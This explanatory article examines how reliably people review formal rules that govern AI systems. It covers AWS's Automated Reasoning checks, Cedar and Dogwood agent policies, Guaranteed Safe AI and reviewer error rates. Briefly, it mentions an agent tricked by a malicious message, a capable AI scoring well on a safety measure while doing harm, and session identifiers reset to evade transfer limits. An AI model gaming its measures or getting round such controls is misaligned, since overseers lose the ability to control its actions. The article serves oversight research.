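Familiarity with formal methods also didn't clearly make people more sceptical. In the 2023 robot experiment, Siu and colleagues found no significant differences in how often the 13 familiar and 49 unfamiliar participants gave each of the three possible answers, regardless of whether the answers were correct. With only 13 people in one group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but nothing suggests that experts were less inclined to call a rule valid. The familiar group was very confident whether right or wrong, and its members' scores varied considerably.

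Researchers have trouble getting better evidence because comparable experts are scarce. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a guide to running such studies, notes that specialists usually know a particular set of methods or even a particular tool. Someone who proves theorems about programs may have little practice with temporal logic. Experience also varies widely within a study. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) describes an experiment at Bosch whose 13 participants had from less than one year to more than ten years of experience in formal methods. *Empirical Formal Methods* suggests testing small skills that people can learn in one class or a short tutorial. This makes experiments practical, but it favours brief training, which is very different from years of work.

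### Practice at finding faults

Someone can use logic for years without practising how to find runs that obey a rule but defeat its purpose. Siu and colleagues note that current training in formal methods includes little manual checking of specifications, apart from small examples and matching single traces to formulas.

No published study appears to have trained people to find unsafe behaviour that a formal rule permits and then tested them on new rules. Hurley and colleagues came closest when they had people draw paths before judging a rule, but this had no clear benefit. They tried it in only a single session, and the feedback covered only whether a path obeyed the rule. People probably most needed to see the dangerous paths they had missed, which the feedback didn't show.

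Programming courses offer a closer model. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) describes exercises in which students write examples of what a program should do before they write the program. Software then checks whether the examples accept correct versions of the program and expose deliberately wrong ones. Earlier research found that students who did such exercises understood the problem better and wrote better tests.

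A similar exercise for overseers could start from a rule with a known loophole. For the parcel robot, learners would see the rule (¬stairs) U deliver and its purpose, "deliver, and never go onto the stairs". They would then write a run that obeys the rule but defeats the purpose, such as one where the robot delivers the parcel and then falls down the stairs. Software could mark the answer immediately by checking the run against both the faulty rule and a correct one. It could also show a dangerous run to learners who wrongly approved the rule. The LTL Tutor already produces faulty formulas and traces that distinguish them from correct ones, so much of the necessary software exists.

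Siu and colleagues think that experience of breaking rules may help more than experience of writing them, and propose learning from how people train for quality assurance, auditing and law. Nobody appears to have tested whether people in these professions judge formal rules better than others do.

The comparison with auditors is weaker than it seems. An auditor often checks whether a company's records comply with a rule, which resembles matching a trace to a formula. In validation, the dangerous run complies with the rule, and the rule is at fault. Much closer comparisons are a tax lawyer who looks for arrangements that the law allows but legislators didn't intend, and a software tester who tries to make a program misbehave without breaking any of its stated requirements.

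Skill at finding loopholes may not transfer to logical explanations of AI behaviour. Lawyers work with familiar kinds of text, past cases and opponents who look for the same loopholes. A lawyer who is good at finding gaps in a contract may not know what a robot can physically do, or that "until" in LTL stops applying once its second fact is true. An experiment could test this by giving lawyers, testers and logicians the same short training in notation and the same faulty rules, then counting the dangerous runs each group finds.

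## How much protection does human approval of a formal rule give?

Companies already ask staff, usually without specialist training, to approve logic that governs AI systems. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, sells one tool that checks a chatbot's answers against logical rules and another that limits what an AI agent may do. In both, a language model can write the rules from an English text, and a person then decides whether to use them.

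### Rules that check a chatbot's answers

The first tool is called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document, such as its parental leave policy, and the tool turns it into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the answer into the same variables. A logic program then checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

The reviewer sees the rules along with what AWS calls a fidelity report. The report links each rule to the statement it came from and scores how fully and accurately the rules cover the document. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* then recommends two kinds of test. The first shows scenarios that the rules allow, starting with those most likely to be wrong. One example is:

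isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 3, eligibleForParentalLeave = true

In this example, full-time employees qualify after 12 months, so the reviewer clicks "thumbs down" and explains the problem in English. The tool proposes a change to the rules, which the reviewer can accept. The reviewer never has to look at a formula, although the tool can display one.

A plausible-looking rule could produce this scenario:

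(full-time ∧ tenure ≥ 12) → eligible

The rule states who qualifies but doesn't exclude anyone else, so it allows an employee with three months' service to qualify. Many people would read its "if" as "only if" and approve it. The same people could easily see that this employee shouldn't qualify. In the experiments on temporal logic, people did best at judging single cases.

However, the scenarios can't reveal every fault. They show only what the rules allow, so a case that the rules wrongly exclude never appears. If the document requires a doctor's note but the rules have no variable for one, no scenario will include one.

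The second kind of test can catch some of these faults. The reviewer enters a question, a possible answer and the verdict the tool should give. For instance, the answer "Yes, you are eligible" should be valid for an employee who has worked full-time for two years. The test fails if the models translate "2 years" as two months, or if a rule wrongly excludes this employee. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* announced in 2025 that the tool can also draft such tests from the company's document.

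AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for this tool. That figure doesn't measure how often reviewers approve the right rules, and software can check answers against a wrong rule with perfect accuracy. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer defined the policy. A "valid" verdict also covers only the parts of an answer that the models translated.

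### Rules that limit an agent

The second tool, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, checks an AI agent's requests to the tools it uses, such as a program that issues refunds. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March. The rules are written in Cedar, a language for stating who may do what. A request goes through only if a "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Because the check happens outside the language model, it still works if a malicious message tricks the agent.

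AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* lets "both technical and non-technical users" describe a rule in English and receive an automatically generated Cedar version to review. The Cedar version comes with findings from an automatic analysis, according to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* states that auditors without a technical background can understand such rules, but cites no study that tested this. Its example is a shop's rule for bulk discounts, which AWS explains in English: a platinum customer gets the discount on an order of 50 items or more, with an exception for limited-edition and seasonal products.

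Suppose a platinum customer orders 60 ordinary mugs and one limited-edition mug. After reading the English version of the rule, the customer might expect a discount on the ordinary mugs. The Cedar version does not allow the discount if the order contains any limited-edition product. The shop may want either result, and a reviewer could approve the Cedar rule without noticing the difference.

The automatic checks are good at finding other kinds of mistake:

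| What the software looks for | AWS's example |
|---|---|
| Tools that don't exist | A rule about a tool called "nonExistentTool" |
| Conditions that nothing can meet | The customer's tier is both gold and platinum |
| Conditions that everything meets | The quantity is either at least 100 or below 100 |
| Rules that cancel each other | One rule permits gold customers' refunds under $100, and another forbids their refunds under $500 |
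| Changes in what the rules allow | An edit to an exception lets more orders through |

The change in the last example is the hardest for a reader to spot. A rule grants discounts on orders of 50 or more items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The exception now covers fewer orders, so more orders get discounts, even though the longer rule looks stricter. For example, an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused. The software checks every possible order and reports that the new rule is "more permissive", but it can't determine whether the editor intended this.

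### Rules about a sequence of actions

Cedar evaluates each request on its own. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about what an agent has already done, such as "only if someone approved this refund in the last 30 minutes". According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's automatic analysis doesn't work on these temporal conditions. Reviewers therefore lose the strongest machine checks for the kind of rule that people misread in the experiments on temporal logic.

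The software still checks that a rule is well formed and refers to real tools, and it shows each rule beside the English sentence it came from. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that this validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". A person has to judge that by comparing the rule with the sentence. Kaufman and Murali's programmers often missed faults when they compared logic with English.

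In Dogwood, the difference can be a single word. Suppose a company wants to limit an agent's transfers to $5,000. The rule can add up either "requests", which the software records when the agent asks for a transfer, or "responses", which it records when a transfer is complete. According to InfoQ, if the agent asks for three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, a rule that adds up responses allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none is complete yet. A rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

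But "request" isn't always the safer word. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If this rule checked for earlier requests, it would count the current request and block every transfer, so it has to check for responses instead.

AWS's own documents seem to disagree about what counts as a request. The guide to writing rules from English states that attempts count even if the software denies them. *Authoring temporal policies* states that the software records a request for each "authorized" attempt and an error for each denied one. Consider a $50,000 limit over 12 hours:

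| Agent's attempt | Total if denied attempts count | Total if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer $40,000 | $40,000, allowed | $40,000, allowed |
| Transfer $20,000 | $60,000, denied | $60,000, denied |
| Transfer $5,000 | $65,000, denied | $45,000, allowed |

A reviewer could understand every symbol in the rule and still not know whether the last transfer will go through.

Testing a rule in a trial can help. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode that records what a rule would decide without enforcing it, but a trial covers only what agents happen to do while it runs. A correct rule can also have gaps that people can't see by reading it. Dogwood's limits apply to one session, and whoever calls the agent's tools chooses the session's identifier. The caller can therefore reset the count by starting a new session, so AWS advises against relying on these limits to stop a determined caller.

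### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal rules to protect people from much more powerful systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should come with a mathematical guarantee. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
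3. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

People would have to trust the specification and the world model, but they would not have to understand the AI or even the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to obtain a specification on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write rules for limited properties by hand. At level 5, AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them. People's tendency to approve wrong rules matters most at this level. A level 7 specification would cover everything humans might want in every situation.

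Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define. Engineers can replace it with something measurable, but a capable AI may find ways to score well on the measure while doing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two versions differ.

The world model can also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each of n steps, a rule that the AI satisfies in the model will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

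Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no one can model the physical world well enough to extend strong guarantees to it. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving safety within a world model just moves the problem to showing that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study specific threats directly.

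*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be cautious without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. Software can also monitor the real system and switch to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. The specification can rule out dangerous states in a particular setting, such as an electrical grid, without capturing all human values. The co-author does not expect the method to work for chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

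The reply also points out that anyone can audit an explicit specification, unlike the values inside a trained model. This is an advantage, but its size depends on how many faults the auditors find.

### What a proof settles

A proof shows that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. It doesn't show that the specification is right, that the proof's assumptions hold in practice, or that the verification software has no bugs.

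Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such problems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three research systems that coordinate work across several computers, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to its surroundings | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
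| The verified protocols | 0 |

The proofs therefore seem to have worked as intended, but some of the bugs could still crash servers or give users wrong results. A careful reader of the specifications might have caught three of the 16 bugs. Most of the others were in code that a person approving the specifications would have had no reason to read.

Such proofs have long taken a great deal of expert labour, even for a small system such as seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is reducing that labour. As an early sign of this, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites language models' progress on one standard set of formal mathematics problems, where the share they could prove rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

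Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash from a memory error if it runs in a single thread and its input stays below a certain size. A computer can check that proof, but a person has to notice that it doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and that a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk will come from people misunderstanding what the proofs cover.

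### What an approval is worth

To estimate how much protection a reviewer might add, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 rules, of which 800 are right. Suppose also that reviewers accept 74% of the right rules and 51% of the wrong ones, the rates at which programmers accepted AI-written postconditions in Kaufman and Murali's study. If there are two reviewers, both have to accept a rule for it to be approved.

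| Review | Right rules accepted | Wrong rules accepted | Accepted rules that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One reviewer | 592 | 102 | 85% |
| Two reviewers whose errors are independent | 438 | 52 | 89% |
| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 592 | 102 | 85% |

One reviewer raises the share of right rules from 80% to 85%, but half the wrong rules still pass. The reviewer also rejects about twice as many right rules (208) as wrong ones. A second reviewer with independent errors blocks another 50 wrong rules but also rejects 154 more right ones. A second reviewer who makes the same errors as the first adds no protection.

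Approval multiplies the odds that a rule is right by 0.74 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.45. If half the rules are right before review, 59% of the approved ones will be right, and if 95% are right, 96.5% will be. The quality of the rules before review therefore matters much more than the approval.

Reviewers' errors are probably partly correlated, because some faults are hard for everyone. For the five functions that Kaufman and Murali examined more closely, the share of people who missed the fault ranged from 18% to 90%, with an average of 51%. If two people reviewed each function without consulting each other, both would miss the fault about 35% of the time, compared with 26% if all the faults were equally hard. The 35% figure is rough, because few people judged each function.

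The risk of error also grows with the number of rules an agent depends on. If each approved rule has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten rules are all right only 20% of the time. AWS lets customers use up to 25 temporal rules together, and under the same assumptions the chance that all 25 are right is about 2%. Some errors may be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

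This calculation can't predict the error rate of AWS's tools or of any other product. The acceptance rates come from short Python functions, not from rules for agents, and the 80% is invented. Reviewers at a bank know its business and may take more time than survey participants, but their rules may also be more complicated. To estimate the error rate, a company would need to add rules with known faults to its reviewers' work and count how many of the faulty rules they approve.

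### What machines can find

The best argument for formal rules is that software can search them for conflicts, gaps and counterexamples, among more cases than any person could check. This works even if people read the rules badly. Suppose software removed half of the 200 wrong rules before the review and kept all the right ones. The same reviewer would then accept 592 right rules and 51 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted rules would be right. That is a higher percentage than with two independent reviewers, and the reviewer rejects no more right rules than before.

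What the search can find depends on what people give the software to compare:

| What people supply | What the software can find |
|---|---|
| The rules alone | Contradictions, conflicts and conditions that are always or never true |
| An old and a new version | Requests that only one version allows |
| The rules and a formal statement of their purpose | Behaviour that obeys the rules but defeats the purpose |

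These searches can also make the reviewer's job easier. The reviewer can judge a single case, such as whether the shop should discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, instead of the whole rule about bulk discounts. The third kind of search is the most powerful, but someone first has to write the rule's purpose in logic and check it.

### Is code or prose any easier to review?

People's mistakes with logic count against formal rules only if the alternatives are better. Without formal rules, a company would have to review program code, give the AI instructions in English or let it act without checks.

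Snook and Harrison (2004) compared logic with code directly in *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation in Java* and found little difference in how well people understood the two. This suggests that logic isn't unusually hard to read, but understanding what a specification states is easier than noticing that it states the wrong thing. Siu and colleagues found no clear difference when they gave people the robots' rules in English instead of symbols, but both versions stated exactly the same rule, and the English in ordinary company policies is much less precise.

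No published experiment appears to have compared how well people find the same faults in a formal rule, a program and an English policy. Such an experiment should let participants use their usual tools, because programmers can run code and Cedar users can use the software to see what has changed.

Even if reviewers did equally well with all three, formal rules would have another advantage over English instructions, because software can enforce them. AWS argues that companies shouldn't rely on instructions to a language model for security, because attackers can trick the model into ignoring them. A Cedar rule that mistakenly limits refunds to $5,000 instead of $500 will still block a refund of $50,000. A wrong rule may therefore offer more protection than a correct instruction that the AI doesn't follow, though the rule can also make people overconfident.

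### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
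- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need independent safety checks under EU law.

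Article 14 doesn't require explanations in logic, and a provider wouldn't meet it just by displaying a formula that overseers misread. It also doesn't set a maximum error rate for overseers. Its most specific rule on checking covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have confirmed it separately. This stops one reviewer from influencing the other, but both can still misread the same misleading image.
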